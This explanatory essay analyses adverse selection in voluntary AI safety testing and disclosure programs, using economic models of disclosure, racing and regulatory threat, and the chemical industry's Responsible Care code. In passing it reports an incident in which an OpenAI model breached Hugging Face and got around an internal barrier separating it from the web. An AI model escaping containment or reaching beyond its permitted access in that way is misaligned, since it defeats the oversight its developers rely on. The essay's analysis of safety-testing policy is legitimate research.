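# Adverse Selection in Voluntary AI Safety Testing and Disclosure

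## What is voluntary AI testing, and what would adverse selection in it look like?

Voluntary AI testing means examining AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior with the consent of a company that is free to refuse. Several companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models let government institutes and outside specialists test them, and publish documents about the risks. A voluntary program is any scheme of testing, disclosure or conduct that a company can legally decline to join, so these arrangements qualify where no law requires companies to take part.

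A voluntary testing program yields information only about the firms that join, and their products may be more or less dangerous than those of other firms. Firms usually know more about their own hazards than outsiders do. Adverse selection occurs when firms decide whether to join based on that private knowledge and the resulting membership defeats the program's purpose.

### Tests and disclosures

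A pre-release safety test checks what a model can do and what it tends to do before the public can use it. Testers may ask for help making a pathogen, set the model to break into a computer network, or look for signs that it deceives the people in charge of it. Developers frequently give government testers a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the US standards institute. Testers can then measure the model's underlying ability as well as its tendency to refuse.

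The timing of such a test limits what it can find. The evaluation company Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, before there was a final version to test.

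A safety disclosure is information about risk that a company gives to outsiders, such as a model card, a safety framework or an incident report. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard format so that would-be users could compare models on fairness to different groups as well as on the usual performance scores. Developers now also use model cards to report safety tests. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes these policies as "commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks". An incident report is an account of something that went wrong. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got around an internal barrier between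 it and the web, as Deutscher reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026).

The company writes all of these documents itself. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues for fuller model cards but concedes that developers have reason to present their systems favorably and may disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", the practice of publishing measurements that give an appearance of safety without making anything safer.

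Outside testing is a partial remedy, but it too depends on the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that evaluators need access to the model and the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that evaluators who see non-public information usually do so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer therefore chooses whether to join, what to show, and sometimes what evaluators may publish, and counting members captures only the first of these choices.

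### Developers and deployers

A developer is a company that trains an AI model. A deployer is a company or person that uses a model in a product or service. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model is a deployer, and a company that runs a chatbot on a model it trained is both. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who deploys it.

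The distinction matters because a good deal of harm arises after release, when deployers are using the model. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools in use at more than ninety organizations during 2025. Pre-release testers could not have observed those attacks. The paper also reports that fewer than half of organizations monitor the AI systems they run for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9% of small firms do. A developer could pass every test in a voluntary program while thousands of deployers, who were never invited to join one, used its model carelessly.

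### The main kinds of program

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, runs the longest-standing American example of government testing by agreement. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced CAISI's first agreements, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models that developers choose to share.

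Developers commit to less when they sign a public pledge. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls on frontier developers to build internal safety controls, put a dedicated team in charge of them, appoint an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. No statute requires signatories to keep these promises.

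Codes of practice are more detailed than pledges and may be closely tied to binding law. For example, the European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign still have those duties and must show compliance some other way, so refusing the code is different from refusing a pledge.

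The newest arrangement brings outside assessors into the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

All four examples address developers. A company that merely deploys someone else's model has little to join.

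### Used cars and insurance

The economics of adverse selection starts from the gap Anthropic describes between what insiders and outsiders know. The classic account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes used cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). An owner who has driven a car for some time knows whether it is good. Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the cars left on the market are mostly lemons.

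In Akerlof's numerical example, the whole market disappears. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price to 0.75 drives out the best of the remaining cars and lowers the average again. At any price *p*, the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

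Hidden information makes adverse selection possible, but whether it happens depends on the mix of sellers and the terms of trade. In the two-grade version of Akerlof's car market in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001), good cars leave the market only if their owners value them at more than the average car is worth to buyers. Suppose a good car is worth 10 to a buyer and a lemon is worth 4, and owners of good cars want at least 8. If half of all cars are lemons, the average car is worth 7 and the good cars leave. If only a fifth are lemons, the average car is worth 8.8 and the good cars can stay.

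Akerlof took the phrase "adverse selection" from insurance textbooks. He asked why people over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance when insurers could charge them more. He answered that as the premium rises, the people who still buy are those surer they will need it, so the average health of the customers worsens. According to one textbook he quotes, the danger exists wherever the customer has "freedom to buy or not to buy", to choose the plan, and to continue or quit. Companies commonly have all three freedoms in a voluntary AI program.

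In the same passage, Akerlof also describes how bad risks can be kept out of an insurance pool rather than drawn into it. Group insurance in the United States covers mostly people with jobs, and people generally need adequate health to hold a job. Insurers thus do their own "adverse selection", as Akerlof put it, and medical insurance is least available to those who need it most.

### Two opposite patterns

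Both patterns can occur in a safety program, and writers on the subject often use the one name for them.

In the first case, firms that are already safe join and risky firms stay out. An insurer would welcome these customers, but a safety program is meant to reduce harm, and most of the harm comes from firms outside it. The firms that join pass their tests, but they would have been safe without the program.

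In the second, poor performers join to use membership to hide their records. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, treats membership as a kind of insurance. A firm that follows its industry's common code can cite this in court as evidence of due diligence, even if its own record is worse than average. The firms with the most to fear from lawsuits and protesters therefore gain the most from joining, provided that nobody screens applicants or expels members who break the rules.

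Members look better than non-members in the first pattern and worse in the second. Fixing the first requires a way to reach firms outside the program, while fixing the second requires a way to check the firms inside it. Lenox, drawing on work with Jennifer Nash on four trade-association programs, reports that dirtier firms tended to join one program and cleaner firms another, so each program has to be examined separately to see which pattern it fits.

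A firm that stays out of a voluntary program is not necessarily dangerous. Lenox allows for "loners", firms that control their own pollution without joining, in some cases because membership alongside poor performers would hurt their reputation. If risky firms join and then improve, the program has reached the firms it should. The pattern becomes adverse when risky firms gain the credential of membership without changing their behavior.

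How easily a developer can do that depends on how much the audit behind the badge verifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, and only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

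### Five firms

A small example separates the quantities that a count of members conflates. Suppose five developers have hazards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where hazard is the harm expected from a developer in a year. The total is 15. The three safest developers join a testing program, and testing halves the hazard of each developer that joins.

Members make up 60% of the firms, but before they joined, their hazards added up to only 6 of the total of 15. The program's coverage of risk, the share of total expected harm that comes from member firms, is therefore 40%. After testing, members average 1 and non-members 4.5, a gap of 3.5. The selection effect is the 2.5 that existed before anyone joined, when the three future members averaged 2 and the other firms 4.5. The remaining 1 is the program effect, the change in members' behavior that happened because they joined.

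The picture changes if the three most hazardous firms join instead.

| Who joins | Share of firms | Coverage of risk | Members' average, before and after | Non-members' average | Total hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three safest, and testing halves their hazard | 60% | 40% | 2, then 1 | 4.5 | 12 |
| The three riskiest, and testing halves their hazard | 60% | 80% | 4, then 2 | 1.5 | 9 |
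| The three riskiest, for cover, and nothing changes | 60% | 80% | 4, then 4 | 1.5 | 15 |

Participation is the same in every row. The second program removes twice as much harm as the first, but its members still look worse than the firms outside, so an observer who simply compared the two groups would judge the best program of the three a failure and a weaker one a success. The third has the same high coverage as the second but achieves nothing. To tell the programs apart, an observer needs data on the hazards of both members and non-members, from before and after the program began. Such data exist for pollution because plants must report their toxic emissions to the US Toxics Release Inventory whether or not they join a voluntary program. AI has no equivalent register of hazards.

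A regulator who sees only the first row's membership list may conclude that most of the problem is under control, even though total hazard has fallen by only a fifth. A regulator who also sees the gap of 3.5 between members and holdouts, and attributes all of it to testing, will expect the two holdouts' average hazard to fall from 4.5 to 1 once they join. Testing halves hazard, so their average would fall only to 2.25. Either mistake makes binding rules look less necessary than they are.

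Officials do talk about participation this way. President Trump said of the September accord that "the biggest people in the world signed that" and called it "a form of protection", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Yet the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's recommended practices before they signed, according to Deutscher. For those practices, the accord could only help by making them harder to abandon later, since the companies have now promised them publicly.

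## Which developers does economic theory expect to opt in?

The September accord required little extra work from its signatories on practices they had already adopted. A developer with none of those practices would have had more work to do, though it might also have gained more from being listed as a signatory. Economic models of voluntary programs include the same costs and benefits. Their predictions about who joins differ largely because of different assumptions about how those costs and benefits change as a firm becomes more hazardous.

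### The decision to join

A firm joins a voluntary program when it expects the benefits, discounted over time, to exceed the costs. *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Videras and Alberini, 2000) uses this condition to study American manufacturers. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak) lists the benefits as a lighter regulatory burden, skills that competitors do not yet have, and a way to show customers that the firm behaves responsibly. An AI developer could hope for similar benefits from a testing program, but it must pay for the tests, fix the problems they find, and accept the risk that bad results reach customers, courts or the press.

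Firms that join a voluntary program may only hope for goodwill from regulators, or the program may explicitly offer it. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two programs of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency described its 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, as "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would neither increase scrutiny of firms that refused nor reduce it for firms that joined. Its later Performance Track program openly offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits.

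The kind of reward can determine which firms join. Suppose that each of the same five developers, with hazards of 1 to 5, values a membership badge at 7.5. Testing costs 2.5, and fixing problems and being exposed cost another 1.5 per unit of hazard. A developer with hazard *h* then gains 5 − 1.5*h* by joining, which is positive only for the three safest. If the program instead offers relief from inspections, with testing just as expensive and revealing as before, the reward might be worth 2.5 per unit of hazard, because a firm with more violations has more to fear from an inspector. The gain becomes *h* − 2.5, and only the three riskiest join.

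A lax test also changes the result. If testers find nothing and require no repairs, the cost of 1.5 per unit disappears and all five developers gain from having the badge, including any that want it only as cover.

Videras and Alberini found some evidence that regulatory relief attracts poor performers. Among 218 large manufacturers, a worse environmental record made a firm more likely to join only when the program dealt with highly regulated pollutants, since relief from light regulation is worth little.

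Other programs offer help instead of relief. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a government that gives technical advice and publicity, which amount to a subsidy, to any firm that adopts a cleaner technology. A firm joins if the subsidy covers its cost of adoption, so the firms with the lowest costs join and those with the highest stay out. To attract one more firm, the government must raise the subsidy for every firm that joins, including those that would have joined for less. Since public money is costly to raise, the best subsidy is smaller than the harm each new member would prevent, and too few firms adopt the technology.

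In that model, every polluting firm does the same amount of harm, so the firms that stay out are costly to clean up but no more hazardous than the others were before joining. AI developers that stay out would also be the most hazardous if the most dangerous practices were the most expensive to fix. That seems likely for a developer with no safety staff, but it is an extra assumption.

### Why silence may not give a firm away

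Customers can draw conclusions about a firm that refuses to be tested. Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under ideal conditions, those conclusions force almost every firm to disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), describes the process, which economists call unraveling. The best firm discloses to set itself apart from the others. The best of the remaining firms then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. If unraveling worked for AI safety, a developer's absence from a voluntary program would reveal that it was among the most dangerous.

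Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers value each firm at the quality they believe it has. Before anyone discloses, customers value every firm at 50. If disclosure is free, each firm above 50 gains by disclosing. The silent firms now average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and the process continues down to zero.

If disclosure has a cost, it stops before every firm has disclosed. At a cost of 10, only firms above 60 disclose at first. The remaining firms then average 30, so those above 40 disclose too. The cutoff falls to 30, then 25, and approaches 20. A firm at the cutoff *t* gets *t* − *c* if it discloses at cost *c*, and *t*/2, the average of the firms below it, if it stays silent. The cutoff settles where these are equal, at *t* = 2*c*. The bottom 20% of firms therefore stay silent at a cost of 10, and the bottom 60% at a cost of 30. At a cost of 50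 or more, no firm has reason to disclose.

Firms that opt out account for more of the total hazard than their numbers suggest. If a firm's hazard is 100 minus its quality, the 20% of firms with the lowest quality account for 36% of the total hazard, and the lowest 60% account for 84%. Raising the cost of participating from 10 to 30 therefore cuts participation from 80% to 40% of firms, but cuts the share of hazard covered from 64% to 16%.

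A developer may also stay silent because it is small. If it earns half as much from a given reputation but pays the same 10 to disclose, its cost is in effect 20. The least safe 40% of such developers stay silent, including some that are safer than larger companies that disclosed.

Cost is only one obstacle to unraveling. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind it, including that quality has a single dimension, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers interpret silence correctly. The single-dimension assumption is doubtful for AI, since a model can be hard to misuse in biology and still deceive its users. They also note that a firm with good results may not publish them if doing so would oblige it to keep publishing when its results are worse. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry, which they suggest is why no cigarette maker wanted to publicize the long-term harm of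 smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.

Unraveling also requires an attentive audience. Suppose half of the customers in the example never notice who has disclosed and value every silent firm at 50. The bottom third of firms then stay silent even if disclosure is free, and the bottom 47% do if it costs 10. Jin, Luca and Martin studied reactions to silence in laboratory experiments (abstract in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*). Participants with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought the other side would believe. A regulator could make silence more expensive by charging non-joiners a default rate that assumes a poor record.

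### Firms that have not tested

Unraveling also fails when a firm may have nothing to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that initially does not know how much harm its product will do but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Its silence lowers customers' opinion of the product only somewhat, because they cannot tell whether the firm is hiding a result or never ran the test.

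In the example with quality from 0 to 100, suppose that half of the firms have never tested and that disclosure is free. Tested firms in the bottom 41% stay silent. Customers value a silent firm at about 41, since the group includes both untested firms, which average 50, and tested firms that are withholding poor results.

Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring firms to publish every test result leads them to run fewer tests. A firm that can withhold a bad result risks only what it spent on the test, while one that must publish also risks losing sales. Mandatory disclosure therefore reveals more of what firms know but gives them less reason to test, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The government could avoid this tradeoff by also dictating which tests firms run, though Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators usually know enough to do that well.

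*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives firms too much incentive to gather information and that sellers should have to disclose. Both papers find that voluntary disclosure produces more testing, but they differ on how much the extra tests are worth.

### The threat of regulation

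A firm may also volunteer because it expects a law if it does not. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a bargain between a regulator and a polluter under the threat of legislation. They find that, with a single firm, some agreement always leaves both sides better off, and the firm generally agrees to cut pollution more as legislation becomes more likely. For example, if a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm should be willing to spend up to 30 to prevent it. If the law would cost hazardous firms more than safe ones, hazardous firms have a stronger reason to cooperate.

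*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) adds consumers who want the law. In its model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether it is still worth organizing to lobby for stricter rules. Firms act voluntarily when organizing is neither very expensive nor very cheap. They can safely do nothing if it is very expensive, and they may not try to dissuade consumers from lobbying if it is very cheap, because doing so may cost more than it saves.

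American data on toxic releases fit the first half of this account. Releases of seventeen chemicals that were then unregulated fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after Maxwell and colleagues allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join them. But membership is an indirect measure of the threat of regulation. And because the firms in the model are identical, it can explain how much an industry does voluntarily but not which firms do it.

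When there is more than one firm, each would prefer that the others make the cuts needed to prevent the law. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator will tax both firms unless their total falls to 16. If both join a voluntary agreement, each cuts to 8 units. If only one joins, it must cut to 6. The table shows their profits, with the first firm's listed first.

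| | Second firm joins | Second firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First firm joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| First firm stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If the second firm joins, the first earns more by staying out, which gives it 100. If the second stays out, the first earns more by joining, which gives it 84 instead of the 64 it would have under the tax. So exactly one firm joins, the industry meets its target, and the firm that stayed out earns more than the one that joined. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns no more than it would under the tax, and the agreement may collapse.

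Free riding does more damage in AI safety than in pollution control, because a developer cannot make a rival's model safer by testing its own more, whereas a firm can offset another's pollution by cutting its own further. Developers that skip testing can also free ride on a shared reputation if a few well-known companies convince the public that AI models are carefully tested. Dranove and Jin mention that an industry's own quality schemes can limit this kind of free riding.

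The threat of legislation has to be credible, and firms can work to weaken it. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the chance of legislation as dependent on lobbying, so a company can spend its money on opposing the law instead of improving its conduct. Lyon and Maxwell describe how industry groups helped defeat President Clinton's proposed energy tax in 1993. The climate plan that followed relied on subsidies and voluntary programs. EPA officials told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used voluntary programs when it had no legal authority to require anything. A government may therefore turn to voluntary measures just when it lacks the threat that would make them effective.

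Firms that resist an agreement can also shape its terms for everyone else. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the one most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. Full membership is therefore not strong evidence of success, because the regulator may have had to weaken the agreement to get every firm to join.

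### Safety warnings in a race

In the models so far, firms keep quiet about bad results because publishing them would make the firm look worse. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) argues that an AI developer may keep quiet because publishing would make it seem too far ahead of its rivals. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but competitors also learned from it that a model could do this.

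Ding's model has two developers, a sender and a rival. The sender has run a safety evaluation and may have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. Only the sender knows whether its research is at an advanced stage. If it publishes a warning, defenders take precautions such as patching software. The rival then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up. Proof of danger makes speeding up riskier for the rival, but a sign that the sender is ahead makes catching up more valuable.

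The sender gains *b* from publishing a warning, partly because an industry-wide accident would hurt it too. Publishing reduces its payoff by *k*, and by a further *K* if the rival speeds up. If the rival does so with probability *x*, the sender publishes when *k* is less than *b* − *Kx*. Ding assumes that *K* is larger for an advanced developer, which has a valuable lead to lose. So whenever the rival might speed up, advanced developers report less often than others with the same evidence.

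In Ding's numerical example, 70% of developers with evidence of a hazard are advanced. Pursuit costs an advanced developer 3 and any other developer 1, reporting costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12, and a warning is worth 4 to the sender. Speeding up is worthwhile for the rival only if the sender is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced and other developers would report equally often. Advanced developers would then send 70% of warnings, and the rival would want to speed up after receiving one. If the rival always sped up, many advanced developers would stop reporting, their share of warnings would fall to 44%, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, advanced developers report 18% of their findings, and other developers report 28%. A developer with a reporting cost of 3 reports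 if it is behind but not if it is ahead.

In this model, paying developers to report can also speed up the race. A subsidy brings in more warnings, and at first a larger share of them would come from advanced developers. The rival responds by speeding up more often, which deters enough advanced developers to keep their share of warnings at 60%. An official who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, of the same quality and from the same mix of developers, and would miss the faster race. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to its sender from 4 to 7, developers report far more, but the rival speeds up every time. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident would be 3.6%. Warnings lower it by 0.02 percentage points when they are worth 4 and raise it by 0.08 points when they are worth 7. In this example a small subsidy is best, and warnings become harmful on balance once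 their value passes 4.95.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely when there is no subsidy. A developer whose only reward is a safer industry would not pay to warn if it expected the rival's reaction to undo the benefit.

A confidential channel works better in the model than a large subsidy. Suppose developers can also warn defenders without the rival's knowledge, though a private warning reaches fewer defenders. A public warning is then only slightly more useful to the sender than a private one, so even a small chance of pursuit pushes advanced developers toward the private channel. That limits how often the rival can profitably react. When a public warning is worth 4, adding the channel cuts the chance of pursuit after such a warning from 61% to 8%. Developers of both kinds report close to a third of their findings, and the reduction in accident risk grows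 more than sixfold, to 0.16 percentage points.

These results depend most on the assumption that an advanced developer has more to lose if a rival speeds up to catch it. That holds only while the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have a reason to issue warnings. The results also require that dangerous findings be more common in advanced projects, that the confidential channel not leak, and that a warning contain no direct information about the model's other abilities. Anthropic's announcement included benchmark results, so its competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone. Other assumptions matter less. For example, if rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, a subsidy raises advanced developers' share of warnings slightly instead of leaving it fixed.

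The size of the effect in practice is unknown. Ding concedes that one cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is evidence that developers react to news of each other's progress, though the rumors were about mathematics and not a safety warning.

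### Commitments with penalties

Ding models developers deciding whether to report a finding, while *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when developers will commit to working safely. It simulates a population of developers who race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy successful strategies. Working safely is slower and costs more, but working unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

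When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below 33%, cutting corners is best for each developer and for the two together. Above 78%, safe work prevails even without enforcement. Between those levels, both developers would be better off if both worked safely, but the unsafe strategy spreads without some form of enforcement.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and if one breaks it, the other can punish it by slowing it down. Developers that refuse to promise go unpunished. In the low-risk range, most refuse and cut corners openly. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise, punish developers that break theirs, and cut corners against those that refuse to promise. As the risk rises further,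 most developers work safely without promising anything. A developer outside the agreement could therefore be cutting corners or working safely, depending on how risky the technology is.

The agreement helps in the middle range because members stop being careful if a developer refuses to join, so refusing brings no advantage. Refusing can still bring an advantage when a company keeps a public pledge regardless of what its rivals do. Penalties also matter. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promised safety and then cut corners, much as firms may join a program to deflect scrutiny. Punishment by an outside institution worked about as well as punishment by the other developer.

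In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but does not harm the public, so the finding that cutting corners is "collectively preferred" at low risk reflects only the developers' interests. A 30% chance of disaster counts as low risk in this simulation. If the public bore part of the damage, safe work would be best for society over a wider range of risk levels.

### Predictions that data could test

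Most of these theories predict that only some firms will join, and that more will do so if tests become cheaper or the rewards of membership grow. The theories also imply that changing a program's rewards or checks will change which firms join. Their conflicting predictions are more useful for deciding between them.

| Question | One prediction | A conflicting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Were members safer than non-members before they joined? | Yes, because safer firms gain more from disclosure (Dranove and Jin) | No, where regulatory relief is worth most to poor performers (Videras and Alberini) |
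| Does a stronger threat of regulation bring more voluntary effort? | Generally yes (Segerson and Miceli) | Only up to a point, after which firms may stop trying to prevent the law (Maxwell and colleagues) |
| Do firms test less when they must publish the results? | No, if they already know how safe their products are, as unraveling assumes | Yes, if they must pay to find out (Polinsky and Shavell) |
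| Do larger rewards for reporting hazards reduce accidents? | Yes, if defenders are the only ones who react | Only up to a point, because rivals speed up (Ding) |

For environmental programs, researchers can answer the first question from the pollution register. The last question is harder to answer because the evidence includes findings that developers chose not to publish. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep confidential logs of the evaluations developers are required to run. Researchers could then compare the logs with the public warnings to see whether developers with larger leads published a smaller share of their dangerous findings.

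## What happened when industries wrote their own voluntary codes?

The Toxics Release Inventory has data on American factories' emissions from 1987 onward, two years before the chemical industry launched a voluntary code called Responsible Care. Researchers have used the inventory to study which companies joined and whether joining made them cleaner.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' stock prices also fell, according to Lenox. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A company that ran its plants carefully could still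 suffer for a competitor's accident.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its member companies, about 180 in all, produced most of the industry's output.

The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbors. The codes set out what a company had to organize, but not how much pollution it had to cut. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

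Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check its work. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the first decade. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. The association relied mainly on embarrassment, at meetings where executives could learn whose company was lagging.

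### Larger, better-known and dirtier firms

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Comparing the firms' total emissions in pounds would have been misleading, because a large plant emits more than a small one and some chemicals are far more toxic than others.

King and Lenox therefore began by weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency response under American law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts count equally. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's "relative emissions" are the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate. They averaged this figure across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, to measure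 how cleanly the firm ran its plants given what they made. They used a separate measure for how dirty the firm's lines of business were.

In 1990, 130 of the firms, fewer than a tenth, belonged to Responsible Care, but over the following years members owned about a third of the plants. Members were larger, concentrated more on chemicals, and had better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies or brands they recognized. Members also worked in dirtier branches and emitted more than predicted for their size and branch. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were larger and dirtier than those that stayed out. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

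However, firms that ran their plants less cleanly were only slightly more likely to join. Membership correlated much more strongly with a firm's size (0.30) and the dirtiness of its lines of business (0.27) than with its relative emissions (0.08). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

Many members had also joined the association before it had a code. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that in a later sample, 89% of observations of members' plants came from firms that were already in the association in 1988 and 1989. Those firms could have left when the code arrived, but they had joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. The members' profile is therefore only indirect evidence of which firms a code attracts.

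King and Lenox add two reasons why members might have looked dirtier than they were. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers. They may also have produced more per worker, which would distort the comparison because King and Lenox measured a plant's size by its number of employees.

### Did members improve faster?

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other firms. When they controlled for firms' size, visibility and past emissions, they found that members' relative emissions improved more slowly, by 0.045 a year on a standardized scale.

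That comparison could still mislead if members differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. King and Lenox therefore also used a "fixed-effects" model, which removes any constant difference between firms by comparing each firm with itself at different times. The estimated shortfall grew to 0.070, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, nearly tripled, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The model could estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

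After the program began in 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to firms that had not joined. If so, comparing the two groups understates the program's effect. But any other event around 1990 that affected non-members more could have produced the same pattern.

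### Separating selection from effect

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that King and Lenox's main comparison does not account for why firms joined. The comparison makes the program look worse than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, and better if they were about to cut pollution anyway. They also criticize one of the sources King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, which is each plant's own report of how its output changed from the previous year. Plants report this figure inconsistently, so one whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

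Their working paper covers 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Between 1990 and 2000, pollution intensity, meaning toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, fell by 11.8% a year among Responsible Care members and by 2.6% a year among other firms. Over ten years, those rates would cut intensity by about 70% for members and 23% for other firms, so a simple comparison would make the program look very successful.

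However, over the whole period, members' plants averaged about three times as much pollution per employee as other plants and had more than twice as many workers. Dirty plants can often still make cheap improvements, and King and Lenox had found that poor performers tended to improve faster the following year. The standard deviation of pollution intensity in this sample was also about ten times the mean, so big cuts at a handful of very dirty plants could lower the members' average even if the typical member did nothing.

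The result changes as the comparison becomes more careful:

| Comparison | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in average pollution intensity, 1990–2000 | 11.8% against 2.6% |
| Similar plants, allowing for size, industry, neighborhood and the previous year's pollution | Intensity about 24% higher |
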